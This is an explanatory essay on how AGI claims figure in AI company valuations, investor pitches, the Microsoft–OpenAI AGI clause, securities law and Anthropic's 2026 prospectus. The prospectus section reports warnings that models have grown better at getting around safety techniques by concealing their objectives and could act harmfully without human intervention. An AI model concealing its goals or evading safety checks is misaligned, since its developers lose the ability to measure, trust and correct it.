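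### Whether shareholders could collect

A company could be the first to build AGI and still pay its shareholders nothing. Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, report that an Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Even if humanity survives, a government might seize the company or tax away its profits. OpenAI has also warned its investors that the role of money after AGI is hard to predict.

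Anthropic's managers could also choose to give the gains away. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it may weigh its stated mission against profit, and its founders control 50.1% of the votes. According to 金融界, Damodaran complains that this structure lets the company do almost whatever it likes with shareholders' money.

If shareholders collect in four out of five AGI cases and get nothing in the fifth, the required chance of AGI success rises only modestly, from 4.6% to 5.8%. The four-in-five figure assumes that property rights will probably survive, and nobody has relevant data on that.

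The risk of extinction is a weaker reason to avoid AI shares than the risk of seizure. Extinction would make every investment worthless, but if a laboratory were seized, its owners would lose money while people who had bought farmland might not. However, an investor whose salary would disappear after AGI might pay extra for shares that would gain value in that situation.

### A payoff without a ceiling

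Some venture capitalists justify their bets on AI start-ups by saying that "the average of zero and infinity is infinity", according to the pseudonymous newsletter The Blind Squirrel (2026), in *The Average of Zero and Infinity is*. If the value of AGI really were infinite, any chance of achieving it above zero would justify any price. The same reasoning would apply to every start-up that mentioned AGI, so it cannot help an investor choose between them. The newsletter compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

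A finite ceiling on the value of AGI makes the calculation meaningful again, but the result still depends on the ceiling chosen. The Blind Squirrel suggests a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, about a year of the world's output. If Anthropic would be worth that much with AGI and $0.6 trillion without it, p needs to be only 0.75% to justify its IPO price. Nobody can reliably tell that probability from 0.1%, at which the company would be worth about $0.72 trillion, less than half its IPO price.

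The growth formula can also produce an infinite value. Uncertainty adds to the exponent in proportion to the square of time, while discounting subtracts only in proportion to time, so each later year eventually adds more to the present value than the year before. Pastor and Veronesi avoid this by assuming that a company's extra profitability fades and that competition arrives. They note that if the extra profitability stayed constant, they would have to impose an upper limit.

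Even with a limit, the highest possible growth rates can account for most of the price. In one of the paper's examples, investors discount dividends at 20% a year and pay 50 times next year's dividend for a share. If they know how fast dividends will grow, the growth rate must be 18% to justify that price. If any rate between 6.1% and just under 20% is equally likely, an average of about 13% is enough. But removing the rates above 19% lowers the average by only half a percentage point, and the price falls from 50 times the dividend to about 20.

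A large possible payoff also doesn't justify a large bet. The Blind Squirrel remarks that an investor who believed in an infinite payoff would need only one share. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, supports a larger but still modest bet. An investor who puts p at 10%, about twice what the price requires in the $20 trillion example, would put about 9% of their wealth into the shares. Even with an unlimited payoff, the figure would be only 17%, because there is a 90% chance of losing three fifths of the money invested.

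Anthropic is similarly limited in how much it can bet on AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that AI might soon match "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, but that he couldn't buy computing power as if this were certain. If he committed to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. Spending in anticipation of AGI therefore reduces what the company is worth without it. If this spending lowered Anthropic's value without AGI from $0.6 trillion to $0.3 trillion, the chance of AGI success needed to justify the IPO price would rise from 4.6% to 6.1%.

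## AGI in private fundraising and in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

OpenAI's first investors had no revenue on which to base their estimates, whereas investors who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 had billions of dollars of it. In May 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company planned to make money. Altman answered that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might get some. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that he believed it. Merchant (2024) argues from this exchange in *AI Generated Business* that AGI took the place of a business plan.

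### What OpenAI told its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in March 2019 created a company that could accept investment, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds, and hoped to work out how to produce a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

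A cap of 100 times matters only if a company might return more than that, so investors could also infer from it how much OpenAI thought AGI could be worth. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that much. (The light cone is everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach.)

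Investors also had to accept that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. In the operating agreement of a later subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, the company warned investors that they could lose everything. It advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it was hard to say "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning gave OpenAI some protection against later complaints, but it also helped the company advertise the scale of its ambitions.

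AGI also helped justify how much money OpenAI asked for. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders calculated that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and by October Altman was describing needs so large that Vanian (2019) called Microsoft's money "petty cash" in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

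Merchant argues that OpenAI talked about AGI most when it needed money. OpenAI put the term at the centre of its charter in April 2018, two months after announcing that Elon Musk, its most important early donor, was leaving the board. It also put AGI in the headline announcing Microsoft's investment. But its statement on a far larger deal with Microsoft, worth $10 billion in January 2023, did not mention AGI. Merchant does not count how often OpenAI used the term when it wasn't raising money, so the pattern may come from the choice of examples. ChatGPT had come out two months before the 2023 deal, so that exception fits Brown and Michael's point that promises matter most before a product has proved useful.

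OpenAI later removed the cap. Altman explained in May 2025 that it had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". The change took effect that October and greatly increased what investors could gain from AGI. thezvi quotes a calculation in which OpenAI becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would get less than 1% of that under the caps, or at most $309 billion, while the 27% stake it received instead would be worth about $8.3 trillion. On paper, its payoff from AGI rose at least 27-fold without any change in the technology. However, OpenAI is less likely to reach that value if it has to compete with many other AGI companies, as Altman expected.

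### Pitches from Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, SoftBank and Meta

Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors was mainly about competition. According to TechCrunch, which obtained the investor deck, the company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and build a model ten times as capable as the best one then available. Anthropic wrote in the deck that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors who believe a claim like this will think it more likely that one company would keep the gains from AGI, however likely they think AGI is.

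That forecast has not held up so far. The top four model providers were nearly level on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, and Anthropic has since lost market share to OpenAI. Investors who believed the deck still made a fortune. They valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023, and it went public at $1.5 trillion. The market grew so fast that Anthropic didn't need to shut out its competitors to reach that valuation.

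Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a pure bet on advanced AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Press reports valued it at $5 billion that September and $32 billion in April 2025, when it still had no product or revenue. If the company would be worth $2 trillion today if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a 1.6% chance of success would justify the higher price. But it would probably be worth something even if it failed, because large companies pay heavily for well-known researchers. Meta hired Gross in 2025 after trying unsuccessfully to buy the company.

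SoftBank pitches superintelligence to its shareholders and lenders and invests their money in companies such as OpenAI. In June 2024 its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders to expect AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people within ten years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank's investors therefore rely on Son's forecast as well as OpenAI's.

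Talk of superintelligence can help a company hire as well as raise money. Meta had a profitable advertising business and did not need private investors to pay for its early AI work. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", the company was trying to recruit researchers from its competitors, some with pay packages reported at over $100 million.

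### Valuations and revenue, 2024 to 2026

The table compares the two laboratories' valuations with their revenue. Most revenue figures are run rates, which scale a recent month's or quarter's revenue to a full year.

| Company and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.4 billion | 46 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | about $13 billion (whole year) | 38 |
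| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | over $20 billion | under 43 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | over $40 billion | under 31 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | 62 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

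The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from Merchant, and the $500 billion valuation comes from Resilience's *AI vs humans* (2025). The March 2026 valuation and the latest run rate, from August, come from the Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). The other figures come from the companies' announcements and press reports. The run rate of over $20 billion is for the end of 2025.

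Revenue grew faster than the valuations did. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while its revenue rose about 67-fold. Sales growth is therefore enough to explain the increase, even if investors did not become more confident about AGI. They may still have become more confident, with competition or higher discount rates offsetting the effect on valuations. Current sales are less able to explain why the valuations are so high. Even the lowest multiple in the table is 22 times revenue, and OpenAI lost money throughout, including a reported $5 billion in 2024 on sales of $3.7 billion.

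### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI had not closed its latest round by December 6, 2026. The talks began in September, after Altman ruled out going public that year. Investors offered to buy in at $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Dina gives OpenAI's previous valuation as $730 billion, which excludes the $122 billion it raised in March. Including that money brings the valuation to $852 billion.

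By the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, excluding the new money. One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that investors were driving the demand. A month later, the target was about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares.

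The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion. Reports disagree about how much OpenAI has raised at that price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeats CNBC's mid-November figure of $15 billion. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) cites a December 1 Financial Times report that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. The Financial Times figure is probably more reliable because the report is later and more detailed. Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026) says the round was still open five days after that report, and cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $13 billion in the third quarter.

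Investors objected to the price and to how much cash OpenAI uses. An investor can believe that AGI is close and still think that $1.25 trillion is too much or that another laboratory will win. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of the adviser's wealthy clients were interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Existing investors gain on paper when a new round raises the value of the shares they already own, so a price that depends on them is weaker evidence of what OpenAI is worth.

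### The AGI clause

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor, but for years its contract gave it no rights to AGI. The exclusion dates from the 2019 investment, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI later stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*.

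This wording excludes only the AGI system, so Microsoft could presumably have kept using older models. Other accounts describe a larger loss. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access. The companies never published the full contract. Even if Microsoft had lost only the AGI system, it would have been selling outdated models in competition with OpenAI's best one.

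The clause originally served OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, because it let the nonprofit take Microsoft's money without giving Microsoft control of AGI. As an investor, Microsoft risked losing its rights just when they became most valuable.

A profit test in Microsoft and OpenAI's unpublished 2023 agreement made it harder to declare AGI early. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

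The ability to earn $100 billion is an odd definition of intelligence, but it makes sense in an investment contract, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers everything it owed them. The definition also left room for argument, because somebody would have had to judge a forecast of OpenAI's earnings rather than money already earned. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

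Microsoft still worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too soon, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025). Microsoft got a chance to renegotiate in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to become a more conventional company. OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of the year or lose money that SoftBank had promised. Sherwood News put the amount at $20 billion, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* put it at up to $10 billion. Microsoft won several concessions in return.

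OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on October 28, and the companies changed them again six months later:

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board, reportedly with a profit test | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | No published term depends on AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
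| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Unpublished | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue, reportedly | Continue until verified AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, a verified AGI declaration would no longer have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's products. It would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to confidential research methods and its share of new revenue. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, thinks the nonprofit got a bad deal, partly because it gave up exclusive control of AGI.

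Both companies still had a financial interest in where the AGI threshold was set. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so a 20% share of it was worth about $4 billion a year to Microsoft. If the payments stopped, Microsoft would have recovered roughly $1.1 billion of that indirectly through its 27% stake in OpenAI. It therefore stood to lose about $2.9 billion a year, which gave it a reason to want a high threshold. OpenAI had a reason to want a low one, and the amounts at stake were growing with its revenue.

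This made OpenAI's public statements about AGI harder to interpret. A claim that AGI was near could attract investors, but it could also put pressure on Microsoft in negotiations. Microsoft, in turn, had an interest in doubting such claims, because OpenAI's board could cut it off by announcing that AGI had been reached. The board still had that power in February 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

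Nobody outside the companies knew what the expert panel would look for. Transformer noted that the definition of AGI was unclear. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but they still did not publish it.

The panel may never have met. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early, but it got a cap on their total and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider. The companies said they wanted greater predictability. This is plausible, because a company preparing to go public would have had trouble explaining to investors that a large expense depended on a secret definition of AGI.

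The negotiations are better evidence of what the companies believed than their speeches, because the companies had to give things up to get the terms they wanted. Microsoft used some of its bargaining power in 2025 to secure rights to models built after AGI, so it presumably had not ruled out AGI before 2032. But it may only have wanted protection in case the definition of AGI was disputed, or in case OpenAI became extremely profitable with systems that few people would call AGI.

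### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

AI executives became less fond of the term "AGI" as their companies' valuations rose. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei had complained in October 2024 that the term carried too much "sci-fi baggage and hype", and preferred "powerful AI". His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested in January 2026 that the concept might be outdated. Nadella proposed judging AI by economic growth instead, with a benchmark of 10% a year.

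Several companies shifted to the term "superintelligence". Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November, days after its new contract allowed it to pursue AGI independently. The term had already appeared in connection with fundraising in November 2023, when OpenAI expected to raise much more from Microsoft and others to build "superintelligence", according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Expects 'To Raise a Lot More Over Time' From Microsoft*.

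The executives' own explanation is that AGI stopped being a useful concept. AI systems now far exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so there may be no single moment when AGI arrives. Researchers with no financial stake have criticized the term for the same reason, as did Amodei before Anthropic's valuation rose sharply.

The Microsoft contract gave OpenAI another reason for caution, since a careless statement about having reached AGI could have become evidence in a dispute. This was probably not the main reason. OpenAI could have used the term more freely after the clause ended in April 2026, but the principles it published that month put less weight on AGI than its charter had. The contract also doesn't explain why Anthropic's leaders dislike the term.

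Critics see AGI claims as a sales technique. Quartz argued that investors would not support OpenAI's $500 billion valuation for small improvements to a chatbot, so Altman had to promise something grander. Merchant similarly argues that the earlier switch from "AI" to "AGI" made a familiar field sound new again. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" itself while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

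This explanation works best for "superintelligence", which promises more than AGI and is at least as hard to check. It works less well for the other replacements, which are easier to check than AGI and so would be a worse choice for an executive who only wanted a promise that investors could never test. Amodei's "powerful AI" came with a list of abilities, including proving unsolved theorems and carrying out tasks that take people days or weeks. Anyone can look up whether an economy is growing at 10% a year.

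## What prospectuses, earnings calls and securities law do with AGI claims

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Dario Amodei said in a video for investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the company did its work right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In its prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei may well believe both, but American securities law also gives companies reasons to express hopes and fears in different documents, because the penalties for being wrong vary with the document.

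### Who can sue over a false statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading investors. They don't have to prove that anyone lied. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

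An investor who buys a share in the offering at $83 and sues over a false statement when the share is worth $50 can claim up to $33, less any part of the fall that the company can prove had another cause. In an offering of tens of billions of dollars, one careless false statement could cost the company a great deal.

Other statements carry less risk:

| Where the company speaks | What investors who sue must usually prove | Special protection for forecasts |
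|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for an IPO | A material misstatement or omission | No |
| IPO roadshow | The same, but a seller who took reasonable care is not liable | No |
| Earnings call of a listed company | A material misstatement, intent or recklessness, reliance on it, and a resulting loss | Yes |
| Private fundraising pitch | The same as for an earnings call | No |

Private investors seldom use their rights, partly because they are professionals who negotiate their own terms and may sign away legal claims based on anything outside the contract.

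### Forecasts, opinions and puffery

Congress created the protection for forecasts in 1995 because companies were avoiding them for fear of lawsuits. A listed company is generally safe if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, which is why earnings calls open with a disclaimer. Even if the warnings are inadequate, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

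The 1995 law's protection for predictions does not cover IPOs or companies that do not yet report to the SEC. A chief executive who predicts AGI by 2030 on an earnings call therefore has more legal protection than one who makes the same prediction in an IPO prospectus. The protection applies only in private lawsuits, not in cases brought by the SEC or criminal prosecutors.

Companies selling shares for the first time can still use an older defence called "bespeaks caution", under which a court may decide that a forecast was not misleading because specific warnings accompanied it. This alone makes long lists of risks useful to a company.

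Courts also dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Our research will transform the world" is probably puffery, but "Our system completes 80% of customers' requests without human help" is not, because someone can check it.

An AGI forecast can be material even if AGI is unlikely. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Under the scenario formula, which also uses both, a 4.6% chance of a $20 trillion outcome accounted for 62% of Anthropic's price. An investor could reasonably care a great deal about a specific claim that raised that chance to 10%.

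Most AGI forecasts are opinions, and the Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* (2015) when an opinion in a registration statement can break the law. A sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the sentence contains a false statement of fact, or if omitting facts about the basis for the opinion makes it misleading. If a laboratory wrote, "We believe we will build AGI by 2029," without disclosing that its own forecasting team had just reported that 2045 was more likely, investors would have a case even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed with the team.

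### Publicity around an offering

The rules also limit what a company can say before investors have a prospectus. Until it files its registration statement, it generally cannot offer shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. There is an exception for short factual notices, which Anthropic used on June 1, 2026, to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice added little except that the company had not set the number of shares or the price and might not go ahead with the offering.

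A private company may also keep publishing factual information of the kind it regularly gives customers. This exemption covers forecasts only if the company already reports to the SEC. An AGI prediction by a laboratory preparing its IPO is not automatically illegal, but the company's lawyers would have to argue that it wasn't an attempt to sell shares.

Executives' remarks to the press have caused trouble for their companies before. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus, which made the company liable for the contents. In 2011 the chairman of Groupon, a discount-voucher company, told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon then had to tell investors to disregard the remark.

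Days after submitting its draft, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The post does not look much like an offer of shares, since it proposes slowing the company's own industry, but critics have long accused Anthropic of using warnings as advertising.

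### Warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus must describe the main factors that make the shares risky. SEC rules discourage listing generic risks and require a summary if the list exceeds 15 pages. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks.

Anthropic says that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It says its own models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work or weaken the training of its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says this may reduce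 its ability to measure their alignment. Losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

In September, before these warnings appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company's staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that Anthropic had discussed such risks for five years with little legal risk and would soon have to describe them in a document that its officers and directors would sign. After Hubinger's post, omitting the risk would have invited lawsuits. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the concern exists even "within our organization".

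Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts its warnings among the most extreme in IPO history. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. They use different standards, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses but restrained compared with what Hubinger had written seven weeks earlier. Nolan adds that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

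The legal duty to disclose risks makes the warnings weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. A company that thought extinction had a one-in-a-thousand chance might include the same sentences on its lawyers' advice. Details that could hurt the company are more informative. Anthropic conceded in a draft of the filing that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

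### Promises in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its public benefit purpose is the responsible development of "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". "Advanced AI" is safer than "AGI" in a registration statement because it has no threshold, so nobody can later show that the company failed to reach it.

The filing opens with a letter from the founders. They believe that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", and that if people manage it well, it "could" speed up science, greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Anthropic also displays this passage on its IPO website. Each claim is an opinion or a conditional possibility, and none has a date. The letter is part of the registration statement, so Section 11's strict liability applies to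 it, but an investor would struggle to find a sentence in the passage that could turn out to be false.

In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) reports that Anthropic's business plan is for Claude to go beyond answering questions and writing code, towards millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last weeks. The plan also describes "closing the loop", or using Claude to build better versions of itself. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public*, Claude already helps run experiments, generate training data, automate safety audits and write code for its successors. Mowshowitz considers closing the loop the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

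"Closing the loop" serves much of the same purpose as AGI does in a private pitch, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead of its competitors. But the claims about what Claude does today are statements of present fact, so Anthropic would be liable if Claude did not help run experiments, just as a company would be if it had invented a customer.

Anthropic went further when it amended the prospectus on November 2, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (reported by Rijo, 2026, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties extra safety measures to what its models can do. Anthropic listed the statement among the risk factors, although many investors would read it as good news.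 The statement is much easier to check than a forecast of AGI because it refers to a written definition and a short period. A company that has already reached such a threshold, or knows that it won't, can't safely tell investors that it "may". Courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

### Losses and commitments beside the promises

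Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72 billion of the loss came from notes that backers such as Amazon could convert into shares. If a company owes an investor a note that will convert into a million shares, and the share price rises from $40 to $60, the company must record a $20 million loss under accounting rules, although it has paid nothing. Much of Anthropic's reported loss therefore came from its rising valuation, whether investors were paying for the prospect of AGI or for sales.

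The operating loss, which excludes the charges on those notes, was only $693 million. Damodaran's figure of more than $8 billion is close to the net loss minus the note charges, so it probably includes other costs that Anthropic does not count as operating expenses. In the third quarter the company lost $567 million on operations, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme.

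Anthropic's commitments matter more to the bet on AI progress. In the November amendment, it put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and although the payments are spread over about two decades, Anthropic needs far higher sales to afford them. The company wrote of its revenue, "We cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all," as quoted in Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, so few buyers can have taken this as a forecast, but if growth stops, Anthropic can show that it warned them.

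### Other AI companies' offerings

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, supported its case for growth in its 2025 prospectus with a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the market for AI computing would grow from $79 billion in 2023 to $399 billion in 2028. It also disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Investors could compare both figures with later results, and they could value the company without any view on AGI.

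MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, uses the term "AGI" more openly, describing itself as committed to advancing AI towards AGI. Its revenue in 2024 was only about $30 million, so its investors had to rely more on a promise than Anthropic's did. American prospectus rules do not govern a Hong Kong offering, but that may not explain the difference, since Chinese technology companies also use "AGI" freely in other settings.

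Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI laboratory, xAI, in February 2026. Musk wrote in the announcement that the combined company would scale up to make "a sentient sun". SpaceX was still private, and nobody could bring a Section 11 claim over that sentence because it was not in a registration statement. SpaceX went public later that year, raising $75 billion by TechSpot's figures, and Section 11's stricter liability applied to any statements about xAI in its prospectus.

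### "AGI" and "AI" in calls and annual reports

The best-known studies of company language count mentions of "AI", and most companies that use the term aren't discussing AGI. The data company FactSet found that 306 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned "AI" on earnings calls between mid-September and early December 2025, compared with an average of 86 per quarter over the previous ten years. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation.

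Counts of "AGI" can include unrelated uses, because the abbreviation also means "adjusted gross income" in American tax documents and is the stock ticker of Alamos Gold, a Canadian mining company. "Superintelligence" has been harder to interpret since September 2026, when the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Percentage increases can also mislead, since a term that went from appearing in 20 calls to 40 would have doubled but would still be absent from thousands of others.

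The executives who do use the terms mostly run companies that build large models or finance them, and they don't all use them to raise expectations:

- Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that Meta's future products would require it to build "general intelligence". By July 2025 he was describing a goal of "personal superintelligence".
- Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said on a call in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was its first goal. Alibaba was announcing a large increase in spending on AI and cloud computing at the time.
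- Satya Nadella said on Microsoft's call in October 2025 that he did not expect AGI, as its contract with OpenAI defined it, to arrive any time soon. Microsoft stood to lose money if an expert panel verified AGI early.

Counting mentions of AGI would not distinguish Nadella's doubt from Wu's ambition. Zuckerberg and Wu were explaining heavy spending to shareholders rather than asking for new money, so even a rise in hopeful mentions would not show that companies were using the term to raise funds.

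### Enforcement against AI washing

Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their AI, and the main cases all concern what a product could do at the time:

| Company and year of case | What it told investors or clients | What the authorities alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that capability |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false |
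| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI tool had detected advertising fraud in customers' data | The tool had not analysed the data, and the reports were fake |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed purchases in online shops | Workers in the Philippines completed them by hand |

The SEC's first two cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, ended in settlements. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both small sums, and neither admitted or denied the findings. The SEC only had to compare the companies' marketing with their software, not prove anything about AI's future.

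Kubient comes closest to an IPO case. The advertising technology company went public in 2020 and told investors about successful tests of its fraud detector. Its chief executive, Paul Roberts, had recorded $1.3 million of revenue for work that Kubient never did. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The case against the shopping app Nate involved the most money from private investors. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that the app ran on AI, when they alleged its automation rate was effectively zero. The charges concerned his alleged claim that the technology already worked, and he probably would not have been charged for predicting full automation within five years.

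The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, takes the same approach. In 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector was only 53% accurate in tests on general text, slightly better than chance. Shareholders are also suing more often. Cornerstone Research counted 15 new American class actions related to AI in 2024, up from 7 in 2023.

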